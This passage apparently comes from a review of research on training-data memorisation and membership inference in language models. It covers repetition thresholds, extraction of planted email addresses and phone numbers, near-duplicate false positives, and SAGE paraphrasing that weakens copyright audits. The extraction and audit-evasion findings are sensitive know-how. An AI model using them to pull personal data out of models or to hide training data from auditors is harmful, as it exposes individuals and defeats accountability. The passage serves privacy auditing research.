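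Across pairs, the effect before post-training correlated at only 0.32 with the effect at the end. A document that stood out in the base model might therefore not stand out in the assistant, even though the average effect was nearly as large.

An auditor would have more trouble than these figures suggest. The reference model had gone through the same post-training, so the effects of post-training largely cancelled out. An auditor with only a developer's finished assistant would have to separate the trace of a document from everything else that post-training had changed.

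### How far the results extend

These numbers come from a single model with a billion parameters and from mid-training, a late stage of its training. The effect of seeing a document once in the preceding 4 trillion tokens of pretraining has far more time to fade, so it could be considerably smaller than 0.0221. Re-running pretraining to measure it would have been too expensive. A larger model could also respond differently.

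The researchers inserted all 7,814 documents into the same run, so they measured the effect of inserting each one alongside thousands of others. Bordt and Pawelczyk had earlier run ten experiments at once while retraining OLMo 2 1B, changing 1.8% of its training tokens, and found that the experiments barely affected one another. But their experiments involved quite different kinds of text, whereas the KTH team inserted thousands of papers from the same archive and found substantial spillover between them. Inserting a single paper would avoid this spillover, which might reduce the variation between documents.

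The experiment may have made detection easier by placing every inserted document at the start of a training chunk, so that the model trained on it with the same context that the researchers later used for scoring. Ordinary training documents often begin partway through a chunk.

The researchers chose the reference ratio as their main measure before the experiment. Afterwards, they added the standardised ratio, the separate thresholds, the collection tests, and the analyses of forgetting and post-training. The main effect is far too large to have come from choosing among analyses, but the exact gains from the later refinements need confirmation on another model. They tested only scores based on token probabilities, so methods that use a model's gradients or internal activations might identify documents that these scores missed.

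## Repetition, timing and corpus size: controlled studies of memorisation strength

The KTH team could vary the number of copies only late in training and only in a small model. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) varied it over whole pretraining runs in *Hubble*. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters from scratch, on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of filtered web text. For each combination of model and corpus size, they trained a standard model and one whose data also contained inserted texts, making eight main models.

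The insertions included passages from books and recent Wikipedia articles, biographies of invented people, and benchmark questions. The researchers removed any web documents that matched these texts. They then assigned each text at random to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, and placed the copies between ordinary documents. Together, the copies made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one.

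Because the number of copies is assigned at random, texts with 64 copies are on average no more formulaic than texts with none, so any difference between the two groups comes from the repetition.

The table shows how well two likelihood scores separated inserted texts from texts with zero copies. The figures are AUCs for the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens.

| Text | Score | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies | 256 copies |
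| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passages from little-read books | Mean log-likelihood | 0.539 | 0.556 | 0.732 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Passages from little-read books | Min-K%++ | 0.545 | 0.620 | 0.813 | 0.987 | 0.949 |
| Invented biographies | Mean log-likelihood | 0.538 | 0.652 | 0.897 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Invented biographies | Min-K%++ | 0.571 | 0.686 | 0.892 | 0.995 | 0.983 |
| MMLU exam questions | Mean log-likelihood | 0.529 | 0.628 | 0.857 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
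| MMLU exam questions | Min-K%++ | 0.580 | 0.731 | 0.943 | 0.994 | 0.986 |

Both scores are close to chance for passages inserted once, as they were in the OLMo 2 experiment, and nearly perfect for passages inserted 64 times, without any reference model. When Wei and colleagues pooled all the inserted book passages, mean log-likelihood had an AUC of 0.629. That figure depends mainly on how many heavily repeated passages the pool contains, as many other published AUCs probably do.

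### Corpus size, timing and model size

On nearly all the tests, memorisation grew more slowly with the number of copies when the models were trained on the larger corpus of 500 billion tokens. The copies were five times further apart in that corpus, so the models had more time to forget each one. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend diluting sensitive text in a larger corpus. This may help developers less than the experiment suggests, because the experiment held the number of copies fixed, and a developer who scrapes five times as much of the web will probably collect more copies too.

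To test timing, they trained six more 1-billion-parameter models and confined the insertions to one half or one quarter of the run. When all the copies came in the first quarter, the final model had not memorised them. When they came in the last quarter, the model memorised more than it did with copies spread over the whole run. Packing the copies four times closer together may explain part of that increase, but the copies were just as dense in the first quarter, so timing matters. In OLMo 2's mid-training, early and late insertions had about the same effect because the learning rate was falling to zero.

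The larger models memorised more at the same number of copies, and the effect became measurable with fewer copies. The smaller models memorised passages from popular books no better than passages from obscure ones, and the larger models did so only slightly better. The researchers had removed matching documents, so the popular passages had more discussion on the web but no extra copies. This suggests that Llama 3.1 70B memorised *Harry Potter* mostly because its text recurs so often, although few books on Project Gutenberg are discussed nearly as much.

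### Why exact reproduction takes more copies

In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, Wikipedia passages with four copies had a significantly higher log-likelihood than passages with none. Word-for-word reproduction did not differ until passages had 16 copies.

A delay like this occurs because token probabilities multiply. Suppose a 50-token passage starts with a mean log-likelihood of −1.5 nats per token and each copy adds 0.02 nats per token, close to the effect of one copy in OLMo 2. Each copy then adds one nat to the log-likelihood of the whole passage.

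| Copies | Mean log-likelihood per token | Generation probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −1.50 | 3 × 10⁻³³ |
| 16 | −1.18 | 2 × 10⁻²⁶ |
| 64 | −0.22 | 0.00002 |
| 70 | −0.10 | 0.007 |
| 74 | −0.02 | 0.37 |

Measured likelihood would rise steadily from the first copy, while extraction would fail for more than 60 copies and then succeed within the next ten or so. In a real model, the shift from failure to success is less abrupt because the gain per copy must shrink as the probabilities approach one, and passages start from different levels.

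Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, found a similar acceleration when they fine-tuned Pythia 410M on planted strings. Their memorisation score, which has a maximum of 1, compares models trained with and without the string. It was 0.007 with one copy, 0.035 with two, 0.178 with four and 0.552 with eight.

The number of copies needed for extraction also depends on what the attacker already knows. One of the invented biographies in *Hubble* gives Dora Sloan's birthplace, university, date of birth and email address, among other details. When the prompt contained most of a biography, attacks on the 8-billion-parameter model recovered the missing detail almost every time with just 16 copies in the training data. When the prompt contained only the name, they succeeded much less often. The model also memorised some kinds of detail better than others, so testing one fact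 from a document gives little evidence of whether the model memorised the rest.

### Contaminated benchmarks

One copy of a benchmark question in the training data was enough to raise accuracy on PopQA (trivia), HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) and PIQA (everyday physical reasoning). The models had mostly learned the particular questions, since they did no better than the standard models on unseen questions from the same benchmarks, apart from small gains on PopQA and some versions of HellaSwag.

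On WinoGrande, contamination could even lower accuracy. This benchmark has pairs of nearly identical sentences with opposite answers, such as "The trophy didn't fit in the suitcase because the ___ was too big" and the same sentence ending in "too small". Models trained on one sentence did worse on its twin than on unseen questions, probably because they carried over the memorised answer. Wei and colleagues also inserted some WinoGrande questions into the training data in multiple-choice form and tested them as fill-in-the-blank sentences, and accuracy fell as the number of copies rose. A contaminated model can therefore score too high on the published questions and too low on slightly altered versions.

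### How Pythia acquires and loses a sequence

The experiments above compare finished models. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (September 2026) examined how individual training updates affect a memorised sequence. They used Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and counted a sequence as memorised if the final model passed the greedy extraction test on it with a 32-token prefix and a 32-token suffix.

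For each model they took 32 memorised sequences with more than five copies in the training data, 32 memorised sequences with five or fewer, and two matching groups that the model had not memorised. They excluded code and sequences that merely repeat a pattern. The analysis has four steps:

1. Load a checkpoint from some point in training, and put the sequence into a batch of ordinary training text.
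2. Calculate how each text in the batch would change the model's weights. Do the same for weight decay, a rule that shrinks all the weights slightly at every update.
3. Calculate how much each of these changes would raise or lower the loss on the sequence.
4. Split each result into three factors, and repeat at other checkpoints.

The factors multiply together:

change in loss = −(sensitivity × size of update × alignment)

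Sensitivity is how strongly the loss on the sequence responds to changes in the weights. Update size is how far the weights move. Alignment ranges from −1 to 1 and is positive if the weights move in a direction that makes the sequence more probable.

In an invented example, a sequence has a sensitivity of 5. When it appears in a batch, it moves the weights by 0.01 with an alignment of 0.3, which lowers its loss by 0.015. The rest of the batch moves the weights by 0.05 with an alignment of −0.02, which raises the sequence's loss by 0.005. At that rate, three batches without the sequence would undo the effect of one appearance.

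In Pythia 1B, the update from a memorised sequence's own appearance had an alignment of 0.3 to 0.4 for frequent sequences and about 0.25 for rare ones. For sequences that the model did not memorise, the alignment was about 0.18. The rest of the training data weakened memorisation of the frequent sequences from early on, and this effect grew, but it had almost no average effect on the rare ones. Eichin and colleagues conclude that frequent sequences need repetition because other training keeps overwriting them. This overwriting was weaker in larger models. Both findings fit *Hubble*, where text seen only early faded and larger models needed fewer copies.

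The causal explanation is less certain than the measurements. The researchers chose sequences by whether the final model had memorised them, and a sequence that is already far more probable than similar text may lose some of that advantage under almost any other training. Pythia's developers also did not publish the optimiser's internal state, so the researchers had to estimate part of each update and leave out momentum, the part carried over from earlier updates.

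The rare sequences may also be less rare than they look, because counting copies of a whole sequence misses repetition of its parts. *Position* (2026), a paper on studying how models change during training, argues that apparent memorisation after one exposure is often the reconstruction of a template or a common pattern. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) counted how often the eight-token runs in a sequence's suffix occur elsewhere in the fine-tuning data. Memorised sequences generally overlapped with the rest of the data much more than other sequences that the model learned in a similar way. Memorised Enron emails were harder to distinguish from the others, probably because headers and disclaimers recur in nearly all of the emails.

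Much of the learning happened early. After 10,000 of Pythia 1B's 143,000 updates, the model's top prediction was already correct for more than 80% of the tokens in the memorised sequences. This accuracy is still far from exact reproduction, which requires 32 correct tokens in a row.

The decomposition also helped predict which sequences the final model would memorise. At the same checkpoint, a simple classifier classified 84.4% of the 128 sequences correctly using the loss alone and 90.6% with the other measurements added, a difference of eight sequences. Eichin and colleagues also set to zero the weights that contributed most to memorisation. After they did this to fewer than one weight in a thousand, the model reproduced almost none of the memorised sequences, and its loss on the others barely changed.

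### How much a model can store

Forgetting is unavoidable if the training data contains more information than the weights can hold. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated that limit. They start from the link between probability and compression: a text to which a model gives probability P can be encoded in about −log₂ P bits. They then separate what a model knows about a particular text from what it knows about text in general:

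unintended memorisation = max(0, log₂ P(text under target model) − log₂ P(text under reference model))

This is the reference ratio for a whole text, in bits instead of nats per token, with negative values set to zero. If the reference model needs 200 bits to encode a passage and the target model needs 180, the target has memorised 20 bits of it. A correct answer to "What is 2¹⁰⁰?" counts as generalisation if the reference model can also work it out. The reference for real text was a model trained on a larger dataset that included the target's training data, so the measure may miss some of what the target memorised.

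Morris and colleagues measured how much small models can memorise by training them on random tokens, which contain no patterns to generalise from. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. As the dataset grew, the total number of memorised bits rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with a million parameters can hold about 5,100 such sequences. Storing each weight with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

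When trained on real text, the models memorised it until they reached this capacity. Once the dataset exceeded the capacity, they memorised less about each text and began to generalise. With enough carefully deduplicated data, they reproduced training passages no more often than unseen ones, so generalisation could explain all the remaining extractions.

The researchers mention a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes, while its training data takes up about 7 terabytes. Its capacity averages 0.002 bits per training token, or about two bits for a 1,000-token article. This average doesn't show how the model divides its capacity between texts. If a novel has 100,000 tokens and takes three bits per token to encode, the model could hold about 96,000 such novels, provided that it stored nothing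 else. The capacity limit therefore prevents the model from memorising all of its training data, but doesn't rule out that it memorised a particular book.

The gain measured in OLMo 2, 0.0221 nats (0.032 bits) per token, is more than 20 times what the capacity estimate implies OLMo 2 1B could store per token on average across its 4 trillion training tokens. If the estimate carries over to that model, it must have retained much less per token from most of its pretraining documents than from the ones inserted near the end.

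Morris and colleagues used the capacity estimate to predict how well a loss threshold identifies members. They measured this with the F1 score, which combines precision with the true-positive rate and is 0.5 for guessing in their experiments. For a model with 1.56 billion parameters, F1 was 0.96 with about 0.8 training tokens per parameter and 0.55 with about seven. They predict an F1 of 0.5 for models with 100 or more tokens per parameter, which includes most current ones. This applies to an average 64-token text and a test based on raw loss. Tests can do better when they use reference models or when the texts are longer or repeated, as the OLMo 2 and *Hubble* experiments found.

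### When likelihood and extraction disagree

In some of these models, the membership test had an F1 of 0.97 while the extraction rate was zero. An auditor who tried only extraction would have missed training data that a simple likelihood test could identify almost perfectly.

Maricato (2026), in *Leak It*, found a disagreement in the other direction. He took 500 documents from the Pile that contain a real email address or telephone number, prompted Pythia models with the text just before it, and drew 32 samples for each. He counted a document as leaked if the exact address or number appeared in a sample but did not appear when he used a prefix from another document. Pythia 6.9B leaked 83 of the 500 (16.6%), and Pythia 410M leaked 5.6%. The larger model's rate was 35.8% in code and 12.1% in prose.

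Membership tests based on the same kind of sampling were almost useless on MIMIR's natural split. A classifier that used only the texts had an AUC of 0.646, and adding the best sampling score raised it by 0.009, an increase that could be due to chance.

A small group of strongly memorised texts can have little effect on the AUC. If 10% of members score above every non-member and the other 90% are indistinguishable from non-members, the AUC is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. A threshold that flags 1% of non-members would still catch about 11% of members, so reporting the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate makes such a group easier to detect.

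The leak rate may include addresses that the model did not learn from the document being tested. Maricato's control shows only that the model does not produce the address everywhere. The model could have guessed the address from a name and an employer in the prefix, or learned it from another page. Matched documents from outside the training data would show how often this happens.

Removing duplicate documents didn't reduce leakage. Pythia 2.8B leaked from 12.8% of the documents, and a version trained on deduplicated data leaked from 14.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. This is consistent with the evidence on repetition, because deduplication doesn't remove all repetition. An address can recur in many different documents, and the deduplicated model made about one and a half passes over its smaller corpus.

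### The repetition level at which text becomes extractable

Noor, Lyu and Jiang (November 2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested extraction and membership inference on the same examples. They fine-tuned four models on 800 email addresses and telephone numbers, with 1 to 50 copies of each, among 75,000 ordinary examples. Training made three passes over the data, so each model saw an address with ten copies about 30 times. To test extraction, they gave each model the text before an address or number and checked whether the greedy output contained that address or number. To test membership inference, they compared the 800 with 1,000 similar addresses and numbers left out of training, using a score based on losses over short windows of text.

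| Model | Membership AUC | Extracted, 1 copy | 5 copies | 10 copies | 20 copies | 50 copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.738 | 0.8% | 46.9% | 88.1% | 94.0% | 100% |
| VaultGemma 1B | 0.697 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6.3% | 45.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.631 | 0% | 16.4% | 64.4% | 94.7% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.514 | 0% | 0% | 1.1% | 7.7% | 61.7% |

An auditor who ran only the membership test would conclude that VaultGemma leaks more training data than Llama, although Llama reproduced far more addresses and numbers. They would also find almost nothing in Gemma 3, which reproduced most of the addresses and numbers with 50 copies. An auditor who ran only the extraction test, on data with up to five copies, would find no problem with either VaultGemma or Gemma 3.

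Each repetition level had used different addresses, so Noor and colleagues repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 with the same 50 addresses at every level. Extraction rose from 0% with one copy to 36% with five and 90% with ten, which confirms that repetition was the cause.

The thresholds depend on the training settings. When the researchers chose these settings separately for each model in a second set of runs, VaultGemma's extraction rate at ten copies rose from 0% to 95.8%. An auditor therefore can't assume that a number of copies that was safe in one fine-tuning run will be safe in another.

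Likelihood scores were also poor at predicting which of the 800 a model would reproduce. Across the four models, with and without gradient clipping (a limit on how far one example can move the weights), the loss had an AUC of 0.691 and the window-based score had 0.544. The number of copies is a much better predictor. For Llama, the extraction rates at the six levels imply an AUC of about 0.96 for the copy count alone. Unlike a developer, an outside auditor usually can't count the copies.

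Clipping delayed extraction in Llama and Gemma 2 but increased it in Gemma 3 at 50 copies. Adding random noise as well, which gives a formal guarantee called differential privacy, reduced extraction to zero in every test. It also reduced Llama's accuracy on a language-inference task to 47%, compared with 81% with clipping alone.

Che and colleagues prove that, in general, neither likelihood tests nor extraction tests can replace the other. They construct a model that has memorised a four-token secret but gives the true token and three decoys equal probability at each position. The secret is then far more probable than an arbitrary string, but an attacker has to choose among 4⁴ = 256 equally likely candidates. When they trained Pythia 410M on data with this structure, a likelihood test separated the secrets from unseen text perfectly, while 16 guesses per secret recovered only one secret in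 16, the rate expected by chance. It's unclear whether ordinary training spreads probability so evenly across decoys, but a similar gap occurs naturally with *The Da Vinci Code*, much more of which Llama 3.1 70B has memorised than anyone could extract. Che and colleagues also show that a model can output a secret in response to one particular prompt while likelihood tests on the original document detect nothing.

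Extraction tests can also give false positives when the secret is easy to guess. Che and colleagues derive a threshold for how unpredictable a planted string must be before its extraction counts as evidence against a model's privacy guarantee. Guessing without access to the trained model reproduced 32.1% of the strings below that threshold and none of the 39 above it.

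## Near-copies and paraphrases: which text was the model exposed to?

Suppose a news agency sends out a story, and dozens of newspapers run it with their own headlines and small cuts. One newspaper sues an AI developer, and a membership test flags the page on its website as training data. The model may never have trained on that page, because training on any of the other versions could have made the page's wording more probable.

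An ordinary membership test can't distinguish these cases. Its false-positive rate is measured on texts that have no near-copies in the training data, but a syndicated story has many. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often the test wrongly indicates that a developer used a particular page when such near-copies exist.

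### Four possible training sets

They consider separately whether the training data contains the disputed record and whether it contains the record's near-duplicates (its "family"). The data can therefore contain neither, only the record, only the family, or both. An ordinary test compares "only the record" with "neither". If the family was in the data, an auditor has to compare "both" with "only the family" to learn whether the exact record was there too.

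If π is the share of absent records that have near-duplicates in the training data, the false-positive rate in use is

(1 − π) × rate without near-duplicates + π × rate with near-duplicates

and an ordinary calibration controls only the first of the two rates.

To measure the second, Liu and colleagues took 200 passages with natural near-duplicates from CC-News, a collection of web news articles, and 100 passages without any. They removed identical copies and fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B in 128 runs. Each run included a random selection of the passages, and half of the runs also included the near-duplicates. They calibrated LiRA, the attack that uses many reference models, on runs without near-duplicates.

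At a nominal false-positive rate of 1%, LiRA flagged 99.7% of the absent passages whose near-duplicates were in the training data. A flag multiplied the odds that the exact passage was in the training data by about 62 when there were no near-duplicates, but left those odds unchanged when there were. If a tenth of absent passages had near-duplicates in the training data, the calculated overall false-positive rate would be about 11%.

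The figure is so extreme partly because LiRA sets a separate threshold for each passage, based on how much that passage's own loss varies between runs. This variation is small, so a modest fall in loss crosses the threshold. A single threshold for all passages flagged 61% at the same nominal rate.

Other scores failed too. With a single threshold and a nominal rate of 5%, mean log-likelihood flagged 88% of the absent passages with near-duplicates in one run and 98% in another. Min-K% flagged 97%, Min-K%++ 82% and neighbourhood comparison 58%. For the passages without near-duplicates, mean log-likelihood flagged only 1.2%. Training can raise likelihoods across a whole domain, as Banaei and colleagues found with unseen arXiv papers, but the low rate for passages without near-duplicates rules out that explanation here.

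The result held with GPT-2 and passages from WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles. At a nominal false-positive rate of 1%, the test flagged 1.4% of absent passages without near-duplicates and 81% with them, compared with 1.9% for the controls. These near-duplicates were less similar to the passages than the CC-News near-duplicates were to theirs.

Deduplication did not stop the test from flagging passages that were absent from the training data. Liu and colleagues measured similarity as the share of five-token sequences that two texts have in common, removed every near-duplicate at 0.8 or above, and retrained the model. At a nominal false-positive rate of 5%, the test still flagged 92% of absent passages whose closest near-duplicate had a similarity of 0.5 to 0.7, and 99% of those at 0.7 to 0.8. It also flagged 66% to 71% of absent passages whose closest near-duplicates had been removed,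 because less similar ones remained.

These results all come from fine-tuning on a small corpus, where LiRA was almost perfect without near-duplicates. One pass of pretraining leaves a much weaker trace, so a near-duplicate that appeared once in the pretraining data should cause far fewer false positives. I would not expect so few for a story that a web crawler collected from fifty sites.

### Why the exact text still leaves a trace

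Even when the training data already contained the near-duplicates, the addition of the exact passage could be detected with an AUC of 0.75, and 0.90 in a run with stronger memorisation.

Whether exposure to an exact text can be distinguished from exposure to its paraphrases depends on the model's training task. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on news texts and paraphrases of them, either to sort the texts by topic or to predict the next token. When the paraphrases were in the training data, the AUC for detecting whether the exact text was there too was 0.53 for the topic classifier and 1.00 for the language model. The classifier is trained only to output the right label, so once related texts have made it confident, the exact text adds almost nothing. Because the language model is trained to predict every token of a particular wording, each further exposure to that wording lowers its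 loss a little more. Even with eight identical copies of a passage already in the training data, a ninth was detectable with an AUC of about 0.87, and the drop in loss was spread evenly across the passage.

To use this trace, an auditor needs reference models trained on the same near-duplicates. When the reference models included all of them, the LiRA test flagged 64% of the passages that were in the training data and 2% of those that weren't. But an outsider can't know which versions of a story a developer collected. When the reference models included only one of eight near-duplicates, the test flagged 70% of the passages that weren't in the training data, at a nominal false-positive rate of 5%. With two near-duplicates it flagged 19%, and with four, 6%.

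An auditor could instead raise the threshold until exposure to near-duplicates alone rarely pushes a text's score over it. The table shows how this affects a test based on log-likelihood.

| In the training data | Flagged at the ordinary threshold | Flagged at the raised threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 5% | About 0% |
| Only the passage | 34% | 0% |
| Only near-duplicates | 88% | 5% |
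| Both | 99% | 17% |

At the raised threshold, the test avoids false positives because it detects almost nothing. At the ordinary threshold, training on near-duplicates alone triggered the test far more often than training on the passage alone, probably because the passage appeared once and could have up to eight near-duplicates.

The same scores are excellent evidence that a model trained on some version of a passage. They distinguished models trained on a passage's near-duplicates from models trained on neither the passage nor its near-duplicates with an AUC of 0.98. That may be enough for the agency that wrote the story, but a newspaper that was one of dozens to print it needs evidence that the model trained on its own copy. Liu and colleagues recommend that auditors say which claim they are testing, and give no verdict on the exact record unless they can rule out near-duplicates. To settle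 that question, auditors need the training data itself or other evidence such as access logs.

### How much an edited copy counts

*The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* measures how much an altered copy of a text contributes to memorisation, relative to an exact copy. Its experiments continue the training of small models on data containing 100-token canaries and altered versions of them, then measure how well a membership test detects the canaries. Comparing these results with those for exact copies shows how many exact copies one altered copy is equivalent to. A value of 0.5 means that two altered copies increase detection as much as one exact copy. The table gives the values for GPT-Neo 1.3B.

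| Alteration | Value in exact copies |
| --- | --- |
| One random token inserted between 20-token pieces | 0.83 |
| 10% of tokens replaced with plausible alternatives | 0.65 |
| 10% of tokens replaced at random | 0.54 |
| Pieces shuffled so that 10% of token pairs change order | 0.53 |
| Half of the tokens replaced | 0.19 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 |

Shared wording matters much more than shared meaning. Replacing 15% of the tokens at random garbles a text, yet such a copy has 0.43 times the effect of an exact copy, more than any of the paraphrases. GPT-4o's paraphrases probably had more effect than Llama's because they kept more of the original wording, sharing about 29 four-token sequences with it compared with about 8. The effect of shared wording also helps explain how models could complete passages after researchers had deleted every exact copy.

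Edited copies are common in real corpora. In SlimPajama, a deduplicated corpus of 627 billion tokens, sequences with about 1,000 exact copies had roughly 4,000 more versions within 14 token edits. Removing repeated 50-token strings, a common form of deduplication, would still leave about 2,500 versions within 20 edits. These figures are extrapolations from 5% of the corpus, for sequences that were already very frequent. Some of these sequences are templates, such as Wikipedia's articles on French communes, so an ordinary paragraph will have far fewer edited copies.

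*Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024) found that almost 30% of repeated sequences in the Pile had another version with at most four tokens replaced. Nik Khah argues for treating membership as a number of copies instead of a yes-or-no label, but a count of exact copies leaves out these near-copies and can understate how often a model was exposed to the text.

### When the developer rewrites the text first

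If paraphrases add so little to the likelihood of the original, a developer could train on a rewritten book and expect a membership test to miss it. Ertan, Böge and colleagues tested this in January 2026 in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*. They imagine a dispute in which a prosecutor can query the model, the accused developer may have rewritten the training data, and the judge never sees that data.

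Their rewriting method, SAGE, has three steps:

1. Split each document into prose and structural parts, such as headers, citations and code, and leave the structural parts alone.
2. Have a language model write three paraphrases of each piece of prose.
3. Keep the paraphrase that best combines similar meaning with different wording.

A harsher version, SAGE-R, also removes the structural parts, names, numbers and dates. Ertan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on original or rewritten texts for three passes, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. They then ran the tests on the original wording. The table shows their results averaged over five kinds of text.

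| Score | AUC, originals | AUC, SAGE | AUC, SAGE-R | Members caught at 1% false positives, originals | Same, SAGE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean log-likelihood | 0.669 | 0.574 | 0.533 | 3.3% | 1.7% |
| Zlib ratio | 0.676 | 0.578 | 0.536 | 3.9% | 2.0% |
| Lower-case comparison | 0.676 | 0.585 | 0.519 | 4.3% | 2.5% |
| Min-K% | 0.564 | 0.529 | 0.512 | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Min-K%++ | 0.634 | 0.552 | 0.522 | 3.4% | 1.8% |
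| ReCaLL | 0.682 | 0.581 | 0.537 | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| CON-ReCaLL | 0.622 | 0.555 | 0.529 | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| Reference model | 0.882 | 0.705 | 0.596 | 17.2% | 5.8% |

The lower-case comparison measures how the loss changes when the text is converted to lower case, and CON-ReCaLL is a variant of ReCaLL that also uses known members as prefixes. The comparison with a reference model had the highest detection rate to begin with, and SAGE cut it by two-thirds. A classifier given only the words of the texts performed close to chance, and so did the scores before fine-tuning, so these results reflect training.

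The rewritten data still seemed useful. Language models acting as judges gave an average score of 49.5 to answers from the model trained on the originals and 52.8 to answers from the SAGE model. But the untuned model scored about 47, so fine-tuning made little difference to this score, and the score isn't a precise measure of how much either model learned.

Rewriting also didn't remove all the evidence. When Ertan and colleagues updated all the model's weights instead of using LoRA, the AUC after paraphrasing was still 0.7 to 0.8. Liu and colleagues also found that detection depended on how the model was trained. When they replaced the CC-News near-duplicates with paraphrases, the test flagged only 10% of absent passages at a nominal 5% level. But after heavier fine-tuning on another news dataset, exposure to paraphrases was detectable with an AUC of 0.89.

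For an auditor, rewriting mainly weakens a negative result, which was already weak evidence. An auditor could score many paraphrases of the disputed text and combine the results, which Ertan and colleagues suggest but did not try. With access to the weights, active reconstruction looks more promising. Yin and colleagues also evaluated it on a paraphrased version of their Olympiad problems, counting paraphrases of training texts as members. The AUC of ADRA+ fell from 0.705 on the original wording to 0.685 on the paraphrases, while that of the reference ratio fell from 0.703 to 0.601.

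Developers can cause this difficulty without hiding anything. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) introduces a 486-billion-token dataset of rephrased web text, and *BeyondWeb* (2025) describes rephrasing as part of preparing a 7-trillion-token dataset for a released model. According to *It's All Training* (2026), several recent models rely on some form of rephrasing.

### Code that behaves the same

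In code, a model can reproduce what a program does with hardly any of its text. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* tests for this by running the code. The model gets a function's opening line and some of the code before it, and writes the rest. An AI coding agent then runs the original and the model's version on about ten different inputs. The function counts as functionally memorised if three conditions hold:

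- The two versions behave identically on at least 80% of the inputs.
- Their text is not closely similar.
- A reference model's version fails the behaviour test.

In one example, a function in the training data contained fixed values for particular cities. OLMo 3 32B wrote a function with a different structure that gave the same output on 80% of the inputs, while the reference model's function gave the same output on none.

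Across four models and five programming languages, 0.3% to 3.4% of functions met all three conditions. The sample included only functions that another language model had classified as containing meaningful logic, so the rate for code in general may differ. For OLMo 3 32B, a text comparison missed 92.2% of the functions that the behaviour test flagged. About two-thirds of the functions it did match looked like the original but did not behave like it.

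The reference models were mostly earlier checkpoints, which had trained on less code overall. Some matches may therefore come from better programming ability, although that is a poor explanation for arbitrary values that nothing in the prompt suggests.

The functionally memorised Python functions had an average of 83 semantic duplicates (code with similar content but different text) in the training data searched, compared with 14 for functions the model did not reproduce. The model may therefore have learned the logic from many implementations. As with the syndicated story, a match in behaviour doesn't identify the file it came from.

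*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) found semantic duplicates of benchmark questions in Olmo 3's training data, which a search for matching strings would miss. In its fine-tuning experiments, training on duplicates of some questions also raised scores on unseen questions from the same benchmark, while training on merely similar material did not.

### What "trained on this text" can mean

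*What Really is a Member?* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2025) defines membership by a text's distance from the nearest training text, as Cooper and colleagues do. The distance can be based on edits, n-gram overlap or difference in meaning, and a distance of zero requires an exact match. A claim that a model "was trained on this text" is incomplete without a specified distance.

At distance zero, the claim is that the data contained this exact version. Likelihoods can support this claim if the auditor can account for near-duplicates, or if someone chose the wording at random beforehand. In *Hubble*, Wei and colleagues randomly chose which of two equivalent sentences to insert. If the model assigns the inserted sentence a higher likelihood, this can reveal exposure to its wording as distinct from its meaning. As with canaries, though, the model may have learned the wording from a copy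 on another site.

A high score against well-matched controls usually supports the claim that the training data contained this text or a lightly edited version of it. But Mangaokar and colleagues showed that planting specially written texts in fine-tuning data can manipulate this evidence. A planted text can differ from the target by more than the agreed limit for a near-copy and still make the test flag the target, so a dishonest author could fabricate evidence against an honest developer. Replacing a genuine near-copy with a specially written one can also hide a real member from the test.

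At the level of paraphrase, the claim is that the model learned the content from a text with different wording. The likelihood of the original wording is a poor test of this claim. The model's behaviour is a better test, as with the city values, but independent sources can contain the same content. A model that gives the correct election result may have learned it from a rewritten version of the agency's story, or from a separate report by a journalist who was at the count.

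## Deployed models and court evidence

Nearly every test described so far needs token probabilities, but commercial assistants usually return only text. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, point out that users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude see neither the probabilities nor how each model divides words into tokens. Post-training and output filters may also suppress a passage that the base model would have completed. Calibration is harder too, because developers rarely disclose enough about their data for an auditor to know which texts were in the training set.

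### Estimating a likelihood from sampled words

Niu and colleagues' method, published in September 2026, approximates a text's likelihood by asking the service for one word at a time:

1. Split the text into words.
2. For each word, send the service all the words before it and ask for the next word only. Repeat this several times (ten in the tests on commercial models).
3. Compare each answer with the true word. An exact match counts as 1, and any other word counts as exp((similarity − 1) / 0.1), where similarity is a measure of how close the two words are in meaning. The average is the estimated probability of the true word.
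4. Take the logarithm of each estimate and average over the text.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with seven known non-members placed before the text, and again with seven known members.
6. Combine the three averages:

score = (mean after non-members − mean after members) / mean alone

If a text's mean token log-likelihood is −4.0 alone, −4.6 after the non-member prefix and −3.8 after the member prefix, the score is 0.2. Higher scores count as evidence that the text was in the training data. The idea comes from ReCaLL, which also relies on prefixes affecting members and non-members differently.

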